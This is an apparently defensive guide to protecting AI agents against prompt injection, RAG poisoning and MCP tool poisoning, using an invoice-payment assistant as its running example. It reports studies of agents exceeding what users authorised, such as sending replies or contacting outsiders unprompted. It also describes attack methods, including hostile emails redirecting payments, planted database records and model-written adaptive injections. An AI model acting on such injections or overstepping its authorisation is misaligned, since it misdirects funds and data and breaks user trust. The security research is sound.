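When several independent sources disagree and their accuracy is known, simple majority voting wastes information. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that the best rule gives each source a weight equal to its log-odds of being right. For a source that is right with probability $p$, the weight is

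$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The application adds up the weights behind each answer and chooses the answer with the larger total. Suppose one source that is right 90 percent of the time supports account A, and two that are right 60 percent of the time support account B:

| Source | Accuracy | Weight | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ | A |
| Second | 0.6 | $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ | B |
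| Third | 0.6 | $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ | B |

Account A outscores account B by 2.20 to 0.81, although two of the three sources support B. The probability of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144, if A is correct, and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036, if B is correct. The answers are therefore four times as likely if A is correct, which gives A an 80 percent probability if both accounts were equally likely beforehand. The weights come from taking logarithms, which turns the multiplication into addition.

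A source that is right half the time has a weight of zero because it is no better than a coin toss. It would take six independent sources with an accuracy of 0.6 to outweigh the source at 0.9. But if six websites copy a single source with an accuracy of 0.6 and the application counts them separately, their total weight is 2.43 instead of the 0.41 they would have as one source, and they wrongly outweigh the more accurate source.

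The rule assumes two possible answers that are equally likely in advance, and sources that make errors independently and have known accuracy. Berend and Kontorovich consider independence the only truly restrictive assumption of the standard setup, because one can easily estimate from data how often each answer is correct.

Estimating each source's accuracy can still cause problems, because a source that was right in all 20 of its test cases has an estimated accuracy of 1, and the formula gives it infinite weight. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight that is always finite, the estimated accuracy minus one half. The source at 0.9 would then have a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.1 each. Account A would still win here, but the best source would have less influence relative to the others, and five sources at 0.6 would be enough to outvote it.

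A more serious problem for security is that past accuracy describes a source before anyone tampered with it. If an attacker takes over the most accurate source, weighting votes by past accuracy gives the attacker the largest vote.

### Combining retrieved documents

Many applications answer questions using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which retrieves passages from the web or a document collection and puts them all in the model's context. A single false or hostile passage can then affect how the model reads the rest. Isolate-then-aggregate methods prevent this by having the model process passages separately and combining the results.

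Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced the approach with a system called RobustRAG. Suppose a user asks for the name of the highest mountain, and one of six retrieved passages falsely gives Mount Fuji. The keyword version of RobustRAG works as follows:

1. The application divides the six passages into three groups of two.
2. The model answers the question three times, each time with only one group in its context. The false passage can affect only one answer.
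3. The application extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating "Fuji" fifty times in one answer still counts once.
4. The application keeps the keywords with high counts, here "Everest", and gives them to the model to write the final answer. The model doesn't receive the passages again.

In a second version, the model predicts each token of the answer separately for each group, and the application combines these predictions before moving on to the next token. Since every probability is between 0 and 1, one group has only limited influence on the result.

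These limits make it possible to prove that some answers will stay correct whatever the attacker writes, as long as the number of malicious passages is below a set maximum. Without an attack, RobustRAG correctly answered 71 percent of the questions in RealtimeQA, a set about recent news, and ordinary RAG answered 69 percent. For 38 percent of the questions, the researchers could prove that RobustRAG's answer would remain correct under attack. The rest had no such guarantee, though many of those answers may survive in practice. In tests with actual attacks, including planted falsehoods and injected instructions, RobustRAG reduced the attacks' success rate from over 90 percent to about 10 percent.

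The tests mostly allowed one malicious passage in ten. Xiang, Wu and colleagues argue that the problem is solvable only when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones, since otherwise even a person couldn't find the right answer from the passages alone. Irrelevant passages don't count toward that majority, so if two of ten passages contain the answer and three contain the same lie, the lie wins even if the other five are honest. The method also counts passages without checking their sources, so an attacker can get several votes by publishing several copies of a page.

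RobustRAG needs a model call for every group of passages. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by combining the passages before the model reads them. It converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and forms every possible combination of a fixed number of passages. It then looks for the smallest region of the embedding space that contains more than half of the combinations, and builds the model's input from the combination at the centre of that region. A few false passages should have little effect on where the centre is.

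With 20 percent of the retrieved passages poisoned, PRA-RAG answered 71 percent of questions correctly on one dataset, MS MARCO, and the attacker's answer appeared 1 percent of the time. The method requires most combinations to be free of poisoned passages, which is stricter than requiring most passages to be clean. If there are $K$ passages, $\varepsilon$ of them poisoned, and each combination has $n$ passages, the condition is

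$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}.$$

Ten passages form 45 pairs. If two passages are poisoned, 28 pairs are clean, which is a majority. If three are poisoned, only 21 pairs are clean, and the condition fails even though seven of the ten passages are clean. The proof also differs from RobustRAG's in that it limits how far poisoning can move the combined embedding but doesn't guarantee that the model's answer will be correct.

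Other defences use the model's own knowledge as the second source. AstuteRAG, as summarised in *RAGSentinel* (2026), first has the model state what it already knows, then checks where the retrieved text agrees or conflicts with it. Tan and colleagues object that this helps little when the model doesn't know the subject, which is often why the application retrieved documents.

None of these methods suits the invoice. The assistant has one email and one register entry, so there is no majority, and it has to decide which of the two to believe.

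### Giving an agent a second tool

Agents can also check a claim themselves if they have more than one tool. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents that answer questions about a company's software. The researchers placed a false record of a security function in a database describing the code, which the agents could access. When the agents had only this database, all three models tested accepted the false record every time.

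The researchers then added a second tool that searched the source code itself, where the function didn't exist. They ran ten trials per model:

| Model | Accepted the false record | Pointed out the contradiction | Rejected the record | Mixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 of 8 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Blind trust in the database fell from 100 percent to between 0 and 25 percent. Most often, the agents reported that the two tools disagreed and recommended an investigation, which is the right response when neither tool is known to be correct. Two of GPT-5-mini's trials failed for technical reasons.

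The effect is large, but the exact rates are uncertain. With no failures in ten trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Claude's zero is also less clear-cut because four of its answers were mixed, and elsewhere in the study the researchers counted a mixed answer as trust if it accepted the false claim. The second tool also gave an unusually clear result by showing that the function wasn't there. In an earlier test, where other records merely failed to support the false claim, an agent dismissed the lack of support by noting that such records don't cover every change.

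The researchers added system prompts that told the models to verify every tool response independently and to treat outside data as possibly compromised. These prompts were useless by comparison. The models mentioned the instructions in their reasoning but accepted the false data anyway.

When asked to take a critical second look, the models objected to clean data as often as to poisoned data. The rate for both was 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 96.7 percent for GPT-5-mini, and 73.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A warning that named the suspicious record and suggested that an attacker might have planted it worked much better, with detection rates of 96.7 to 100 percent when the agents used real tools. However, writing such a warning requires already knowing which record to suspect.

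Keeping old versions of the database helped only in some cases. Agents could tell that a record was new if it was missing from an earlier version. But when the attacker changed an existing record, the agents still trusted it in 96.6 to 100 percent of trials, because records often change for ordinary reasons.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues recommend read-only access as the first defence, because it closes the direct route through the agents' tools whatever model the company uses. Data can still enter through other routes, such as the process that builds the database. An attacker could also poison both tools, but changing the source code would normally require passing code review. The second tool is valuable largely because different people control write access to it.

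### Running the task again

Tao and Yin used their ToxicBench benchmark to measure how altered tool results mislead data-analysis agents and to test ways to recover. The original tables were still correct, so an agent that checked them again could find the right answer.

Researchers gave 118 tasks to an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 and compared four methods. Every run in the table includes the altered results.

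| Method | Tasks completed correctly (%) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 89 | 16.9 |
| A second run that doesn't know the first answer | 100 | 35.9 |
| A second run that checks the first answer | 90 | 33.6 |
| The same, with a checklist in both runs | 97 | 39.8 |

Repeating the task with no instruction to verify anything did best, probably because the tool altered only the first suitable result, so the second run could get correct data. The instruction to check may have worked better than the scores here show, because a program assigned them. When people scored a subset of 20 tasks, the success rate of the second run with that instruction rose from 80 to 100 percent, the same as for simple repetition.

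In a more controlled experiment, Tao and Yin isolated the effect of the evidence using 24 tasks on three public tables. They started from first attempts that contained altered results, then had the agent either start again or review its earlier work, twice for each task. With correct data, starting again succeeded in all 48 attempts and reviewing in 47. When the new data was also fully altered, both methods failed all 48 times. Success in this experiment depended on the data the second attempt received, and hardly at all on whether the agent started again or reviewed its work.

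Tao and Yin also ran 1,572 trials in which the tool could alter results repeatedly. In 101 of them, the agent checked its work and still gave the attacker's answer. In 78 of those, every relevant check returned altered data. In the other 23, at least one check returned unaltered data, though that data wasn't necessarily enough to settle the question. A record showing that an agent verified its answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right, unless the record also shows what the agent checked it against.

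### Testing answers instead of counting votes

Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, compared voting to an independent check when several tools are wrong at once. The task was to classify records of network connections as harmless or as one of five kinds of attack. Four detectors each gave an answer, and Zhang made up to three of them give the same wrong one.

The independent check uses the raw connection data, which the corrupted detectors can't alter. It measures whether a connection is closer to known examples of one kind of traffic than to examples of any other. Zhang's method takes an equal-weight vote among the detectors and accepts the winner if the detectors largely agree and the check supports it. Otherwise, it uses the check to test the leading candidates. A fixed rule or a language model makes the final decision, and either can return no answer.

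The table gives the percentage of correct classifications when the same detectors stayed corrupted throughout. Declining to answer counts as an error.

| Method | No detectors corrupted | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 | 71 | 31 | 0 |
| Vote weighted by measured reliability | 100 | 98 | 53 | 7 |
| Weighted vote, with the check as a fifth voter | 100 | 100 | 86 | 53 |
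| Qwen2.5-7B without the check | 100 | 72 | 29 | 7 |
| Check tests the candidates, fixed rule decides | 100 | 100 | 100 | 83 |
| Check tests the candidates, Qwen2.5-7B decides | 100 | 100 | 91 | 87 |

Weighting detectors by reliability helped greatly when one was wrong, but it failed once the attacker controlled several. The log-odds rule may explain the failure. Two of the detectors were almost perfect in ordinary use, so each would get the maximum weight of 8 in Zhang's system, while the other two would get about 5.0 and 1.5. An attacker who took over the best two would outvote the other two by 16 to 6.5.

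An earlier version of Zhang's method chose which candidates to test using log-odds weights, which it re-estimated from how well the detectors agreed. When two detectors were persistently corrupted, they agreed with each other and so appeared highly reliable. The correct answer was among the two candidates only 60 percent of the time, compared with 99.5 percent under equal weights, and the check couldn't confirm it when it wasn't a candidate. Removing the weights from this version raised the fixed rule's accuracy from 77 to 100 percent.

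These results overstate the check's value, because by itself it classified every connection correctly. Zhang therefore mislabelled 5 to 30 percent of the check's reference examples, which reduced its accuracy to between 90 and 59 percent. With at most one corrupted detector, testing the candidates was then only about as accurate as the faulty check. It even overruled the detectors when all four were correct, while the vote that included the check as a fifth voter stayed at 98 percent or better. With two or more corrupted detectors, testing the candidates was still better. The choice depends on whether the tools or the check are more likely to fail, and a company can't know that without measuring the check's accuracy.

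The language model also misread the evidence. In the earlier version, models chose the attacker's answer in 307 of the cases sent to them for a decision. The check supported the correct answer in all 307, yet 88 percent of the models' explanations cited it as support for the wrong answer. The fixed rule used the same numbers and never made this mistake. Zhang recommends using a fixed rule where one is good enough, telling models plainly which answer the check supports, and ignoring a tool's self-reported confidence, because an attacker who controls the tool also controls that number.

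Zhang's tests used small open-weight models, simulated corruption and a laboratory dataset from 2017, and the attacker didn't adapt to the method. An attacker who could change the network traffic itself, not only the detectors' reports, could mislead both the detectors and the check.

### Where checking stops helping

A verification source can be poisoned like any other. If the invoice assistant can update the supplier register from emails, a thief can send the new account number in one message and the invoice in the next, and the invoice will pass the check. The register is useful only if changes to it need separate approval. Nearly anyone can edit a public reference such as Wikipedia, including the person who made the claim.

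A verification server's reply could carry hostile instructions into the context of a model that reads it, either from the server itself or in a passage it quotes. An MCP server also adds its tool definition to the context, so the hash and signature checks for other tools apply to it too. For the invoice, the safest arrangement is for ordinary code to query the register, compare the numbers and pass on only "match", "no match" or "not available", a fixed list like the one in the dual-model pattern. This protection is weaker for claims that need an explanation. A hosted service also receives every claim it checks, which may rule it out for confidential matters.

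Checks also take time. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* reports that cross-checking adds 200 to 500 milliseconds, which is trivial for a payment but noticeable if an agent checks dozens of claims in sequence. Repeating the whole task roughly doubled the time in Tao and Yin's tests. Zhang's method called the language model for 0.7 percent of connections when no detectors were corrupted, 54 percent when one was, and every connection when two or more were. An attacker could therefore make the system slow and expensive by causing the detectors to disagree. Checks that require a person are slower still, and a company that holds every payment until someone confirms it by phone will soon face pressure to stop.

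Many claims have no second source. A new supplier isn't in the register yet, only the supplier may know why a delivery is late, and an early news report may be the only account of an event. More searching can make matters worse, because it tends to find copies of the original claim. *AutoVerifier* (2026), a system for checking technical claims, rates each source's independence as high, medium or low, using signs such as shared authors, institutions and citations, and gives less weight to sources with closer ties. But giving dependent sources less weight doesn't create an independent one. A company paying a new supplier can ask the bank whether the name matches the account, call a number it found itself, or hold the payment until someone has confirmed the details.

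## Testing the defences together

Suppose the company has given its invoice assistant every kind of defence described so far: strict schemas, pinned tool definitions, labelled emails, a model trained against injection, limits on actions and a check against the supplier register. It still doesn't know how often a hostile email would succeed. The published figures for these defences come from different models, tasks and attacks. In their review of the field, *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) warn against comparing results directly when defences work at different layers. To find out, the company has to test the whole assistant with its own tools and the kinds of email it receives.

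### What to record

| Quantity | What it measures | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal | A hostile email redirects a payment |
| Task success without attack | Share of tasks completed correctly | The assistant drafts the right payment for a genuine invoice |
| Task success under attack | The same share with an attack in the context, counting only runs without harmful side effects | It drafts the right payment although the email also contains an injection |
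| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless items that a defence blocks or flags | The assistant holds a genuine invoice |
| Harm attempted | Share of attacks after which the model proposes the harmful action | The model writes a call that would pay the thief |
| Harm done | Share of attacks after which the harmful action takes effect | The thief receives the money |

An attack success rate can count attempted harm or actual harm, so testers should state which they counted. If the model tries to pay an attacker and ordinary code blocks the payment, the company loses no money, but it depends on that one piece of code. The two counts can differ widely. In Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment, the secret reached the attacker's server in only 12.1 percent of the attacks they counted as successful.

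A test also needs a comparison without the attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, gave an email assistant tasks that authorised it only to read mail. When an email falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to reply, Llama-3.3-70B sent a reply in 54.0 percent of cases. When the same email lacked that claim, it sent one in 49.8 percent. Most of the apparent attack success here is therefore a general failure to stay within the user's request.

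The proportion of alarms that are false depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose one email in 1,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 90 percent of hostile emails but also flags 2 percent of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 emails, it correctly flags nine and wrongly flags about 200. An employee who checks the flagged emails would find a real attack in about one of 23, and might soon stop reading them carefully.

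### What MCPTox and MCPSecBench measure

Two benchmarks for MCP, MCPTox and MCPSecBench, both report attack success rates, but they count different things.

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested tool poisoning with the definitions of 353 real tools from 45 servers. Each test added a poisoned definition to a server's genuine ones, gave the model an ordinary request, and recorded the tool call it wrote. *MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on complete applications, including some that don't depend on the model, such as intercepting messages between client and server.

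| | MCPTox | MCPSecBench |
|---|---|---|
| What it tests | 20 model settings | Claude Desktop, OpenAI's platform and Cursor |
| Attacks | 1,348 cases of tool poisoning | 17 kinds of attack, with 15 runs of each per application |
| What counts as success | The model writes a call to a legitimate tool that would do the harm | The attack breaks one of the benchmark's security requirements |
| Other outcomes | The model ignores the attack, refuses, or calls the poisoned tool itself | The application refuses, or the attack fails for technical reasons |
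| Added defences | None | Two |
| Task success and false alarms | Not measured | Not measured |

On MCPTox, attacks succeeded 36.5 percent of the time on average, and 72.8 percent of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini, the highest rate for any model. Even the model that refused most often did so in less than 3 percent of cases. These models are now old. The most successful attacks, at 46.7 percent, changed a value in the tool call, such as the recipient of an email, without changing which tool was called.

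The MCPTox score can overstate harm, because the benchmark never runs the model's tool call and a later check might have blocked it. The score can also understate how easily a poisoned definition influences a model. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the model obeyed the poisoned definition but called the poisoned tool itself, and these cases made up 18.9 percent of the failures.

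On MCPSecBench, tool poisoning succeeded in all 45 runs without added protection. This is consistent with the much lower average on MCPTox. Repeating an attack 15 times shows how reliably that attack works, while MCPTox's 1,348 different cases give a better idea of how many poisoned definitions work.

MCPSecBench also shows why an attack success rate of zero can mislead. In 15 runs on OpenAI's platform without added protection, indirect prompt injection never succeeded, but the application never refused it. By the benchmark's definitions, all 15 attacks failed for technical reasons, so the result is not evidence that a defence worked.

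Yang and colleagues then tested two published protections on 11 of the attacks. On average, MCIP-Guardian stopped 17.9 percent and Firewalled Agentic Networks stopped 28.9 percent, though the second average counts two attacks as zero because the protection doesn't cover them. Results depended heavily on the application. With MCIP-Guardian, one data-theft attack never succeeded on Claude Desktop but always succeeded on Cursor. MCIP-Guardian also raised the cost of a round of testing on Cursor from 11 to 46 cents. Neither benchmark measures task success or false alarms, so a company would still have to find out how much ordinary work each protection disrupts.

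### Three layers that each stop 80 percent

Suppose the company has three layers of defence, and each stops 80 percent of attacks when tested alone. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.008,$$

or 0.8 percent. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first layer misses 200, the second misses 40 of those, and the third misses eight.

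But if all three layers miss the same 200 attacks, the second and third add nothing, and 20 percent get through. The tests of single layers are consistent with either result. They are even consistent with no attacks getting through, if at least one layer catches each attack.

In practice, defences often fail on the same input. A false account number gets past the schema, the template and the trained model. In Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner, the length check caught nothing that the instruction check had missed. Defences are less likely to fail together if they rely on different evidence, for example if one examines the email's text and another checks the account number against the register.

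To measure how much the defences overlap, a tester can run the same attacks through all the layers and record which layers stop each attack. The tester can also switch off one layer at a time. If the number of successful attacks doesn't change, that layer adds nothing against those attacks, though it may help against others.

Even 0.8 percent is high if an attacker can keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be $1 - 0.992^{100}$, or about 55 percent.

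### What 45 failed attacks can show

Indirect prompt injection succeeded in none of Yang and colleagues' 45 runs across the three applications with Firewalled Agentic Networks in place, compared with nine successes without the defence. That is a clear improvement, but it doesn't show that the true success rate is zero.

If each attack succeeds with probability $q$, the chance that 45 independent attacks all fail is $(1-q)^{45}$. The upper 95 percent bound is the value of $q$ for which this chance is only 5 percent:

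$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/45} \approx 0.064.$$

A true success rate of up to about 6.4 percent, or 64 successes in 1,000 attacks, is still plausible. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation, which is 6.7 percent here. To bring the bound below 1 percent, a tester would need 299 independent trials without a success.

The 45 runs are weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because they aren't 45 independent attacks. Each application had only 15 runs, which on their own give a bound of about 18 percent. The runs also repeated one kind of attack, so they provide little evidence about emails that take a different approach. A tester should vary the attack's wording, goal and location, and repeat the tests whenever the model or its tools change.

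### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

A larger test doesn't help much if its attacks aren't tailored to the defence. Most benchmarks use attacks that predate the defence, so a developer can adjust it until those attacks fail. Real attackers can still adapt their attacks to the finished defence.

The attacker's goal matters as well as the wording. Xiang and colleagues point out that benchmark attacks usually try to trigger a tool call very different from the one the user wants. A defence can block these attacks by restricting the choice of tools, which probably explains much of PlanGuard's perfect score on InjecAgent. An attacker could instead change the amount of a payment the user requested, or the condition under which the agent makes it.

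An attack can also fail because it is in the wrong place. InjecAgent's attack texts come from tool results. When Wang and colleagues moved them into tool definitions, they succeeded 0.1 percent of the time against one model, while attacks written for tool definitions succeeded 41.8 percent of the time. Testing only the first set would have made the model seem almost immune to tool poisoning.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested Meta-SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter model on 4,300 injections that people had written for a public competition, and it never sent an unauthorised email. But it replied to 88.2 percent of the emails that falsely claimed permission, far more often than the undefended Llama model did. It also replied to 85.1 percent of the emails without the claim, so the training seems to have made it worse in general at respecting the limits of the user's request.

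The difference was even larger when the attacks targeted a specific assistant. Against an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's fixed emails succeeded 0.67 percent of the time. They then had a second copy of the same model write the emails, with access to the assistant's instructions and up to 45 attempts per scenario. These emails succeeded in 96.7 percent of 150 scenarios. The first email worked 61.4 percent of the time, so much of the increase came from writing for this assistant rather than from repeated attempts. The best emails, unchanged, also worked on three other models 63.3 to 92.6 percent of the time.

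Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that stronger attacks, adapted to the defence, could bypass published defences against prompt injection.

Xiang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks allow adaptive attackers, or at least give an attacking model a description of the defence. A company can do the same in its own tests. A low score against fixed attacks still has some value, since many real attackers make little effort, but it is almost no evidence of how the defence would perform against a determined one.

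### The argument that agents may always be open to injection

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that some of this vulnerability will remain however well developers train their models. They apply contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, to an agent's actions. In this theory, whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information, and the terms on which it is shared. An attacker can make a forbidden action look appropriate by lying about any of these, for instance by claiming that the user has already agreed. The email doesn't need to contain a command, so a model that perfectly separates commands from data could still take the forbidden action.

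The formal argument has three premises:

1. The agent decides what to do from its observations, which include verified evidence and unverified text.
2. In some situations, whether an action is appropriate depends on a claim that the agent can't verify.
3. An attacker can produce exactly the same observations when the claim is false.

The agent observes the same thing whether the claim is true or false, so it must take the action with the same probability, $p$, in both cases. When the claim is false, $p$ is the chance that the attack succeeds. When it is true, $1-p$ is the chance that the agent blocks a legitimate action. These two error rates add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other, and at least one of them is 0.5 or more.

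For example, a supplier might email new bank details from its usual address, and a thief who has taken over the mailbox could send an identical email. If the assistant accepts such emails 30 percent of the time, it accepts 30 percent of the thief's and rejects 70 percent of the supplier's. If it always accepts or always rejects them, it gets one of the two cases wrong every time.

The proof is sound, but it applies only where all three premises hold. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it doesn't show that such situations exist in every deployment. If a trusted source tells the assistant whether the change is genuine, the two cases no longer look the same and the theorem doesn't apply. A call to the supplier on a known number could provide that information.

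Their broader conclusion depends on an informal argument that attackers can invent an unlimited range of situations, while each verification method covers only some claims. This is persuasive for a general-purpose agent that reads anything and acts without asking, but less so for an invoice assistant that can take only a few harmful actions, because the developer can choose a check for each one. The 96.7 percent figure also comes from an assistant instructed not to ask the user before sending an email, which ruled out the simplest check.

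### What restricting actions can still guarantee

A rule in ordinary code doesn't remove the trade-off, but it lets developers choose in advance which error to accept. If the code allows payments only to accounts in the supplier register, no email can trigger a payment to any other account, however convincing it is. Every genuine change of account then has to wait until someone updates the register, but a delayed payment is usually better than one sent to the wrong account.

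Other restrictions give similar guarantees. Untrusted text can't add a step to a fixed program, and an assistant with no email tool can't send email. These guarantees hold even against untested attacks, provided the code is correct and the attacker can't change the register or the rules. But they cover only what the code forbids, so a false invoice could still lead the assistant to pay a genuine supplier for something the company never ordered.

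Stating a limit in the prompt is weaker than enforcing it in code. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested models on 100 email threads that combined an authorised internal request with an unauthorised request to contact an outsider, with no attacker involved. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65 percent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 percent. When the user added that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only to 12 percent for GPT-5.2. Code that blocked external messages until the user approved them would have prevented all the unauthorised contacts.

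Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that strict isolation makes agents less useful. If an email correctly states that a department head has approved a travel refund, an agent that can't act on outside text will ignore a real approval. Xiang and colleagues accept that general-purpose agents can't be perfectly secure, and aim to make successful attacks require more resources. The invoice assistant can meet a stricter standard for payments because the company can list the permitted accounts.

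### What official guidance asks for

The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), came out in May, before the protocol's July revision. It recommends checking every tool call against a schema, expected ranges and the context in which the data will be used. It also advises companies to separate components by how far they trust them, run tools in sandboxes with minimal access, and send outgoing connections through a filtering proxy. Companies should treat every tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, even if they have vetted the tool.

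The guidance also recommends signing messages, and MCPSecBench supports this. Attacks that intercepted messages between client and server succeeded in every run on all three applications, and neither added protection covers them. A signature would reveal that someone had altered a message in transit, but not that an authorised server had sent a harmful one.

The measurements give less support to the NSA's advice to scan outputs for forbidden keywords and signs of injection. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner missed 25 of 45 attack scenarios. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two detection models, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on emails that falsely claimed permission and near-identical emails that didn't. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59. The test was especially hard for them because they saw only the email, not what the user had authorised.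 The NSA itself advises caution with security proxies that inspect MCP traffic, because they are still maturing.

The NSA's recommendations don't include checking a tool's factual claims against a second source. A company could follow all of them and still pay a thief whose email contained nothing but a false account number.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models. Its *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* attributes the problem to models processing instructions and data together without clear separation. According to OWASP guidance quoted in the blog post *OWASP LLM01:2025*, it is unclear whether any fool-proof prevention exists. OWASP's *Input threats* lists general controls for attacks through a model's input, with special emphasis on limiting the effect of unwanted behaviour. This guidance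 is consistent with the experimental results and the impossibility argument.

SC Media reports three more specific recommendations from OWASP:

- **Ask the user to confirm irreversible actions.** This can resolve an ambiguous case, but only if the user has better evidence than the model. An employee who sees nothing except the supplier's email can't tell whether the new account is genuine. The dialog must also show the whole value without scrolling.
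- **Separate and label external content.** SC Media describes this as one of the best defences in OWASP's view. The measurements are less favourable, since delimiters made almost no difference in Dhouib and colleagues' tests and adaptive attacks defeated them.
- **Treat the model as an untrusted user during testing.** The jump from 0.67 to 96.7 percent is a strong argument for this advice.

### Signs that a layer has failed

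Testing before release can't cover every attack, so the company also needs records that show when a defence has failed. The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, hashes of the results. With a few additions, such as the tool definitions in use and changes to the register, these records would reveal most of the signs below.

| Failure | Layer that should catch it | Sign that it did not |
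|---|---|---|
| A tool call contains an invalid value or an extra field | Schema validation at the server | A completed call fails when someone checks it against the schema again |
| A tool definition changes after approval | Pinning | The definition in the context doesn't match the approved hash |
| A new tool definition contains an instruction | Review before approval | The agent's behaviour on unrelated tasks changes after the tool is added |
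| An email contains an instruction | Templates and model training | The model proposes an action that the user's task doesn't need |
| The model proposes a forbidden action | Rules in ordinary code | The action appears in the log as completed |
| An email gives a false account number | Check against the supplier register | A payment goes to an account that differs from the register, with no recorded confirmation |
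| Someone plants a false account in the register | Separate approval of changes | The account changed shortly before a payment, and nobody outside the email exchange confirmed it |
| The agent sends private data to an outsider | Filtering proxy for outgoing connections | The network log shows a connection to an address that isn't on the approved list |
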